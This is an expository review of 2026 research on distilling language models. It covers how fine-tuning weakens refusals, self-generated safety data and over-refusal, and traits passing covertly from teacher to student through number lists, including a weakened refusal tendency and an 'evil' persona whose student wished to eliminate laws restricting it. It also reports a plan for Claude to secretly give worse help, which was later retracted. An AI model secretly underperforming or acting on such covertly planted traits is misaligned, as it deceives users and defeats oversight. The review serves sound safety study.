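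Training in the chat format did more damage than training in the plain format in every row. The students also learned more of the intended material in the chat format, where their score for word overlap with reference answers rose by 6.5 to 9.2 points, compared with 1.3 to 4.9 points in the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues suspect that an assistant's refusals depend on the markers around the user's turn, and that training on thousands of examples in which the assistant complies weakens this link.

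The plain format may partly hide the damage instead of preventing it. When Budathoki and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench in plain format, the students trained in that format complied much more often than the original models. Compliance rose from 35.2 to 50.6 percent for Llama, from 19.9 to 41.0 percent for Gemma and from 44.9 to 57.7 percent for Qwen. This resembles the experiment in which a student lost capability only in the mode that matched its fine-tuning text.

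Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain format and deploying in chat format, although they note that this is unusual and needs more testing. This approach may help a company that controls how users reach its model. It offers less protection for an open model, because anyone who runs it can choose the format.

They also measured each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. After chat-format training, the direction's similarity to the original was only 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-format training. These measurements also used the chat format, so they confirm that plain-format training left chat behavior mostly unchanged, but they don't show what happened to refusals in plain format.

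### Whether the student's format is to blame

According to Budathoki and colleagues, the student's format is the main cause of the damage. They base this on an experiment in which the teacher and student could read the same prompt in different formats. The figures are changes in attack success from the original student, in percentage points:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
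|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +3.1 | +17.6 |
| Plain | Chat | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Chat | Plain | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Chat | Chat | +35.3 | +27.6 |

These results don't support the claim. For Gemma, giving the chat format to the student alone added 2.3 points, less than the increase with neither model in chat format, while giving it to both added 35.3. Llama did far worse on HarmBench when the two formats matched, even if both were plain. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the damage mainly to matched chat formats, which fits the numbers better. The 17.6-point rise may be a fluke, though, because with two other versions of the loss, the Llama student trained in plain format stayed at about 12.5 percent, close to where it started.

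Plain SFT on the reference answers, in chat format and without a teacher, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2 percent. The student's chat format was therefore enough to raise the rate when no teacher was involved, and a teacher reading plain text seems to have kept it down. The paper doesn't explain why. A developer who trains on text alone has no teacher format to choose, so the SFT result is more relevant to them, even though the dataset's answers did not come from a teacher model.

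Some of the SFT figures in the paper are too low by a factor of 100. The main table lists Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, as 2.98 percent before SFT, 0.0096 after plain-format SFT and 0.04 after chat-format SFT. AdvBench has 520 prompts and the scores average two runs, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 1 in 1,040, or 0.096 percent. The SFT entries must be fractions, meaning 0.96 and 4 percent, so chat-format SFT raised the rate slightly rather than lowering it. The same mistake affects the SFT results on JailbreakBench and those for Gemma.

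Gemma's score on SORRY-Bench after plain-format SFT is also uncertain. It is 28.71 in the main table and 17.80 in an appendix. The higher figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to Llama's score after chat-format SFT. Gemma's score after chat-format SFT is 53.2 percent throughout the paper.

### Safety data the student writes itself

If another model's answers can weaken a student's refusals, one remedy is to have the student write its own. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, did this with small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The method has four steps:

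1. A frozen copy of the student receives each harmful prompt with an added note, which says that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse.
2. The same copy answers harmless prompts without the note.
3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, discards any unsafe answers.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers, with the note removed from the prompts.

As with prompt erasing in Orca 2, the student has to produce the refusal from the request alone.

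Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the student's own words. Suppose the original student, $p$, answers a harmful prompt safely with probability $\alpha$. Let $p^+$ be the distribution of its safe answers, rescaled to add up to one. For any target distribution $r$ that contains only safe answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\ln\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is unavoidable because it depends only on how often the student already answers safely. If it does so 20 percent of the time, the term is $-\ln 0.2=1.61$ nats. The second term measures how much the new answers differ from the student's own safe ones. A teacher's wording and style make it larger, and it is zero only if the target is $p^+$ itself. The added note also changes the mix of answers somewhat, so the advantage over a teacher is not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence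 doesn't ensure better performance.

A simpler approach is to skip the note and keep only the safe answers that the student happens to write. When Lee and colleagues tried this, they kept a prompt only if all five of its sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the student answers safely 60 percent of the time has only a $0.6^5$, or 8 percent, chance of passing this filter, so the training data consists mostly of prompts the student already handles safely. This did not improve the safety of Qwen3 8B.

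The next table compares ThinkSafe with three other safety training methods. SafeChain uses the same prompts as ThinkSafe but takes its answers from DeepSeek-R1, a teacher with 685 billion parameters. STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples from a larger teacher, and DirectRefusal adds a fixed piece of reasoning to ready-made refusals. The columns show the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, the share of safe XSTest prompts refused, and the average score on four mathematics and science tests.

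| Training | 0.6B: harmful | 0.6B: safe prompts refused | 0.6B: reasoning | 8B: harmful | 8B: safe prompts refused | 8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3) | 68.4% | 5.2% | 45.0 | 35.1% | 0.4% | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 43.9% | 83.6% | 40.6 | 24.4% | 37.6% | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 58.6% | 0.0% | 39.9 | 41.2% | 1.2% | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 22.4% | 41.7 | 24.4% | 6.8% | 78.6 |
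| ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 6.4% | 44.0 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 78.4 |

ThinkSafe reduced harmful answers the most at both sizes, and its measured drawbacks were small. Across the seven students Lee and colleagues trained, average reasoning scores changed by −1.0 to +3.5 points, and refusals of safe prompts rose by at most 2 points. They didn't measure general helpfulness in conversation.

SafeChain made the 8-billion-parameter student less safe, just as o1-mini's answers had made Gemma less safe. On StrongReject, another test of harmful requests, the student's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.5 to 39.0 percent. SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same prompts, so the difference in their results most likely comes from the source of the answers.

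Even a teacher smaller than the student can cause problems. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on safety data that a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family had written with the same kind of note, and the student's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

ThinkSafe was not the safest method for every student. On an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, 21.3 percent of HarmBench answers were harmful after STAR-1 training, compared with 27.1 percent after ThinkSafe. But the STAR-1 student refused 12 percent of safe prompts, compared with 1.6 percent for the ThinkSafe student, and its average reasoning score was three points lower. ThinkSafe's safety scores may be somewhat inflated, because Llama Guard 3 both filtered its training data and judged the harmful answers in the tests.

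The method depends on safety knowledge that the student already has, so it may not work for a base model. But writing the data and training the smallest student took only about three hours, a seventh of the time needed for reinforcement learning with a safety reward. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly higher reasoning average (45.7 compared with 44.0) but a less safe student.

### Limiting over-refusal

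Training a student on refusals in its own words can still teach it to refuse too much. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used a recipe like ThinkSafe's and aimed to teach Qwen3 8B a narrower boundary, where it would refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted manipulation but answer factual questions about the same election.

The added note failed to produce an acceptable refusal for about a fifth of their prompts. The student may most need training on these prompts, so they tried again with stronger notes until only 0.2 percent remained. After training on the resulting refusals, the student declined 84.8 percent of the harmful political prompts, up from 9.5 percent. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent, even though the training data covered only politics. But it also refused 74 percent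 of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2 percent, so much of its apparent safety may have come from refusing anything that sounded risky.

This student had trained only on refusals. Adding harmless examples reduces the problem, and the student's own answers again seem to work better. Some versions made a single attempt at each refusal and added about 5,000 harmless prompts. In these, the student refused 15.2 percent of XSTest's prompts when SafeChain's teacher had written the harmless answers and 5.2 percent when the student had written them. Unsafe answers became slightly more common. The self-written answers had also passed a check that the others had not, so their source may not explain the whole difference.

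Examples close to the boundary also helped. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On the one subject they tested, adding nearly 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the refusal data cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, but it also lowered correct refusals of the harmful prompts from 91.9 to 87.7 percent.

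These results also make the improvement from o1-mini's simple refusals harder to interpret. Those students trained on refusals without harmless examples, and Zhang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. The students still solved mathematics problems, so they did not refuse everything, but they may have become safer partly by refusing more sensitive requests in general, including harmless ones.

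### Distilling only the words of refusal

Training a student on whole answers also changes parts of its writing that are unrelated to safety. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, tried to limit the change to a few words. Their teacher is the student itself with its refusal direction added to its internal states, which makes it refuse nearly everything. It refused 96 to 100 percent of AlpacaEval's ordinary requests, including one about cleaning a showerhead.

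By comparing this teacher's token probabilities with the original student's, they picked the 50 tokens that the added direction favors most consistently, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The student then wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position, training compared its probabilities $p_S$ with the teacher's $p_T$, but only over the set $V_{50}$ of selected tokens:

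$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{v\in V_{50}}p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

This sum is part of the reverse KL divergence, the version that averages over the student's answers instead of the teacher's. Because the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, each term is smallest when the student's probability is $1/e$ (about 37 percent) of the teacher's. If the teacher gives "sorry" a probability of 0.5, the loss pulls the student towards 0.18. That may help explain why the student becomes less extreme than its teacher. When Li and colleagues removed this effect by rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to one, Qwen2.5 7B became safer but lost three points of general ability.

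The table shows each student before and after training. Attack success is an average over seven tests, and general ability is an average over five, including AlpacaEval.

| Student | Attack success | AlpacaEval win rate | General ability | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 96.0 → 94.8 | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 96.0 → 94.0 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
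| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 92.8 → 90.8 | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 96.2 → 95.3 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

Helpfulness seems to drop only slightly, by one or two points of AlpacaEval win rate. But this version of the test compared the models with Alpaca 7B, which is so weak that a moderate loss of quality might hardly show. The refusal figures come from ordinary requests, not from safe prompts that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

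The loss in general ability also depends on the decoding method. The table's general ability scores, except for AlpacaEval, come from students that always chose the most probable token. When the students sampled at temperature 1.0, the general ability score of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60.1 to 55.6, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and coding.

The benefits were clear for the Qwen students and slight for Llama 3 8B. The method is also sensitive to the choice of tokens. In one variant, Li and colleagues selected them from text written by the original Llama 3 8B instead of by the constantly refusing teacher. Most of the selected tokens were paragraph breaks, and the attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 1 to 75 percent.

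Preference training gave mixed results in this comparison. DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences raised Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate from 3.8 to 15.8 percent and cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 96.2 to 79.3 percent. BFPO, a preference method that relies on large amounts of general data, lowered the same model's attack success rate to 2.5 percent and kept its win rate at 95.9 percent. SafeSteer's attack success rate on that model was higher, at 3.5 percent, but SafeSteer was safer than BFPO on the other three students.

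Li and colleagues tested SafeSteer on assistants whose refusals were largely intact, not on students whose refusals distillation had already damaged. Such students may be harder to repair, because the method builds its teacher from the student's own refusal direction. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, chat-format training turned the refusal direction away from the original and, in Gemma, roughly halved how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts.

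## Teacher traits that students pick up unintentionally

A student can learn traits from its teacher's answers that the developer did not intend to copy. Zephyr's student picked up ChatGPT's stock disclaimers from UltraChat, and Olmo 3 learned to give in to users who disputed a correct answer, although none of its training conversations showed an assistant doing so. A filter can catch disclaimers but is much less likely to catch a trait that no single example displays. In some experiments, a student acquired its teacher's preference for a particular animal from lists of numbers the teacher had generated.

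### Students that name the wrong developer

If a teacher's answers include "I was developed by OpenAI" and nobody removes the sentence, SFT trains the student to repeat it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case in which Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI developer page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed datasets that many companies share.

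When Li and colleagues tested 27 models, seven showed confusion about their identity, though Spark by then named its developer correctly. *Just Ask* (2026) found a similar share, with 11 of 41 models claiming that another developer, most often OpenAI, had made them.

Models misidentify themselves much more often when the question is indirect. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) wrote 12 prompts, including one that asks the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and finish the label that names its maker. If a model evaded the question, another model asked up to three follow-ups, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the conversation. Among 16 recent models, MiniMax-M2.5 directly stated a wrong identity in 82 percent of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

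These rates are poor evidence for or against distillation. The rate fell from 61 to 11 percent between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, and from 74 to 14 percent between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the newer versions had more training on their own identity, so a low rate may only mean that the developer taught the model its name. A small model distilled from its own company's larger one would also have a low rate. A high rate may come from the large amount of web text about ChatGPT rather than from distillation. Li and colleagues collected cases of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3, and of Google's Gemini-Pro calling itself Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Krishna and Jain describe their evidence as correlational.

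To find out why some models misidentify themselves, Li and colleagues compared how often those models used each part of speech. Because the outputs differed, they concluded that the false claims were hallucinations and not a sign of copying. This comparison can expose a rebranded model, but it can't rule out distillation, because a student trained partly on ChatGPT's answers would also write differently from ChatGPT.

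### Scores for closeness to a teacher

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, proposed two scores and applied them to models from 2024. For the identity score, a program repeatedly rewrote 50 prompts to make a model contradict known facts about itself. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25 percent of attempts. A stricter rule counted an answer only if it contained identity keywords and the prompt did not. Under that rule the figure was 7 percent, so many of the prompts may have suggested the wrong name.

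The base version of Qwen2.5 72B claimed another identity in 21 percent of attempts, while the assistant version never did. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that base models are more heavily distilled. A simpler explanation is that developers teach a model its name during assistant training, and a base model has learned only from its pretraining text.

The second score measures how similar a model's answers are to GPT-4o's in style, structure and content. An LLM judge rates each pair of answers from 1 to 5. An older version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. To validate the score, Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the evaluation data. On one of the three prompt sets, its similarity rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. The score therefore responds to copying, but they tested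 the student on prompts it had trained on. Two capable models can also give similar answers because both are right, or because they learned from similar sources.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is the name that Cloud and colleagues gave in 2025 to a stranger form of inheritance, in which a student acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student:

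1. A system message tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number lists. In an example from an owl-loving teacher, the prompt gave 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the answer began 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student trains on the remaining lists by ordinary SFT, without the system message.
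5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

After training on 25,800 lists, a student that used LoRA at rank 1 named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a student that trained all of its parameters named it only 3 percent of the time. Rank 1 is the LoRA setting that most limits how training can change the model.

Researchers have disagreed about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and vanished when they trained every parameter. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for all ranks. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. A student also acquired the preference strongly when they trained all its parameters on 500,000 different lists. Repeating a small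 set of lists many times worked less well than adding new ones. The effect is therefore not specific to LoRA, although it's easy to miss in a small experiment.

Nief and colleagues also trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system message that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the same message and in 0.9 percent under Qwen's default one. A test that uses a different system message from training can therefore miss an inherited trait almost entirely.

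### Why numbers can carry a preference

The original explanation of subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. According to the theory, training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions (summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

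A simplified case shows the reasoning. Let both models start at parameters $\theta_0$, and let the trait shift the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

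$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Fitting the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher as a whole, including the part of $\Delta$ behind the teacher's preference for cats. If the student starts from different parameters, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with a shared start, the result covers only the general direction of a small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will become visible.

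Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same initial parameters as the teacher trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it still learns to classify digits.

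In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that, in language models, the message about loving an animal acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal states, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Animals whose vector couldn't change the original model's preferences, such as rabbits and frogs, did not transfer either. Feng and colleagues later got both rabbits and frogs to transfer at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate, so a weak vector seems to make transfer difficult but not impossible.

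### How much the shared starting model matters

Early results suggested that the effect required the teacher and student to start from the same model. Tang and colleagues tested this on small base models, changing one factor at a time. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference for the animal. The researchers counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. By chance, this would rarely happen more than 5 percent of the time.

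| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

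The last column covers only the students that beat all controls, so typical gains were smaller than those shown. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Traits can therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually small.

Feng and colleagues found the same contrast in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

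Part of what passes from teacher to student may be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 percent in another.

### A weakened tendency to refuse

A teacher could pass on poor safety behavior in the same way as a harmless trait like a favorite animal. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi et al., 2026) measured how much of a deliberately weakened refusal tendency reaches a student. The researchers weakened Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by subtracting part of each model's refusal direction from its internal states. Each weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the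 original model trained on those answers with LoRA. Control students trained on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts.

The transfer ratio $\tau$ compares the rise in the student's attack success rate with the rise in the teacher's:

$$\tau=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{student}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

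For the most weakened Qwen teacher, this ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4)=0.61$. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It omits the mildest setting, where the teachers had hardly changed, so the ratio means little.

| Strength of weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen $\tau$ | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
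| None (control) | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher failed on nearly every prompt, while the Qwen student got worse steadily. Neither student's training data contained harmful requests, so a developer inspecting the prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

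It's less certain that the transfer was subliminal, because König and colleagues discarded broken answers but did not filter out visible signs of the change, such as fewer warnings or a more compliant tone. They also did not test a teacher weakened along a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of similar size has the same effect. At the highest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, so the ratio of 0.25 at the next-highest setting is more reliable.

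*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a strict test by using only number lists from a teacher whose system message made it evil. LLM judges rated 2.0 percent of a control student's answers to 300 open questions as unsafe, compared with 10.7 percent after training on 10,000 of the evil teacher's lists and 33.7 percent after 40,000. When asked for a wish, the student trained on the most data wrote that it wanted to eliminate the laws that restricted it. Yet its probability of opening with a refusal such as "Sorry" on a standard set of harmful requests hardly changed, so a refusal test alone would have missed the problem.

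### Teachers from another model family

Most outside developers distill from a larger teacher in another model family. The teacher and student then share no initial parameters, so the strongest results on subliminal learning don't apply directly. König and colleagues limit their findings to distillation within a family. Their teacher and student were also copies of the same model, so their ratios probably overstate the risk for a small student with an unrelated teacher.

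However, a trait can pass from teacher to student in more ways through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which Draganov and colleagues had a teacher with a hidden fondness for, say, Catholicism answer instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Rules and an LLM judge removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference, but students from other model families still picked it up.

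Subtle wording explains at least part of this. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one in 200 of the filtered answers. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) could often identify the topic of a hidden bias by comparing the average meaning of the answers with that of clean ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher had written the data and 0.46 when they did not.

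Students pick up the teacher's specific trait more reliably when they train on more data. Dong and colleagues tested 16 animals and measured whether the student's preference for the intended animal rose more than its preference for any other. This happened for 2 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. With little data, a student of a tiger-loving teacher might prefer lions instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that students pick up traits related to the teacher's. A small pilot run can therefore look harmless or point to the wrong trait, and current distillation datasets are often much larger, with around a million examples.

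Dong and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's assigned identity transfers to a student from a different model family. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed all model names from the off-topic training data it generated, and trained a Gemma student on that data. With 100,000 examples, the student ranked GPT first among the possible identities, even though its teacher was Qwen. This is another reason not to infer a model's teacher from the name it gives.

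When the teacher and student are unrelated models, unwanted traits are more likely to spread through visible habits and subtle wording than through a signal that works only when the two share parameters. The risk is less clear for a student that begins as a pruned copy of its teacher, as the Ministral 3 models did, because it keeps some of the teacher's parameters and none of these experiments tested such a student.

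## Disputes over distilling from proprietary assistants

Outside developers who want a very capable teacher often use a commercial assistant, whose owner may forbid using its answers to train a rival. Companies that distill their own models don't have this problem. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and gives much of the credit to internal distillation from Opus. In 2026, the disputes over distillation by outsiders grew from a question about contract terms into a conflict between the United States and China.

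### What the terms forbid

Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research in 2023, partly because of license terms. Meta's license for LLaMA prohibited commercial use of LLaMA and any model built on it, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. The team still published its data and training code, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's parameters.

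For years, such terms mainly restrained people who chose to obey them. According to Interconnects, academics and open-model developers in the US worried about the terms until late 2024, but no provider took action against a smaller developer. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Other companies were less strict. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

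Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 the company announced that it would enforce this rule by having Claude Fable 5 give less effective help without telling users (quoted in Willison, 2026). A wrongly flagged customer therefore could not have objected. The company expected the measure to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A day later Willison quoted an apology from the company, which called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff".

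### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that US intellectual property law hardly applies to distillation, which critics often call theft. Copyright protects a model's software code, which a distiller never sees, and it does not cover AI-written text without enough human authorship. Training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented invention. Trade secret law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but an assistant gives ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

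The same training run could be lawful or unlawful depending on how the developer obtained the teacher's outputs. Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract, but since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Using false identities to regain access after a provider has cut it off might be enough.

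The trade secret part of this argument may already need revision. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused several companies of doing this. If Anthropic could prove it in court, its trade secret claim would be stronger under Sokhansanj's argument. One recent lawsuit included a trade secret claim over using prompts to get around a model's restrictions, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

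### The allegations of 2026

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it alleged that they had breached its regional restrictions as well as its terms. In June it also accused Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. The September report covered seven companies and gave much larger numbers. All the counts in the table are lower bounds.

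| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
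| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count | |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from SCSP, a US policy group that favors a strong response, describes the company's earlier figures as allegations that haven't been independently verified.

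The totals may also include exchanges that were never used to train a model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If true, this is a serious breach of those customers' privacy. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

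OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On September 30 it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The US government had by then taken the US companies' side. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that distillation was the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training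 cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

The advisory lists models and capabilities but gives no underlying evidence. The agencies list a dozen US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

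### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported this in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They added that the agencies had provided no evidence, and that the ministry had said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models.

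The accused companies have said less. When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered the same newspaper's request for comment. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

The charge of a double standard has some merit, given Musk's testimony and the years in which nobody enforced the terms. But it does not answer the main accusation. Anthropic and the US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to fraudulent accounts and access without permission. In its reported reply, the ministry defends the technique but does not address the fraudulent accounts.

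### The October defenses

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that figure covers only the tokens of Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude must still show its final answers to every paying user, and models such as Alpaca and Vicuna needed only a teacher's final answers for training.

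The estimate also depends on what Anthropic can detect, because the count would leave out any campaign the company failed to notice.

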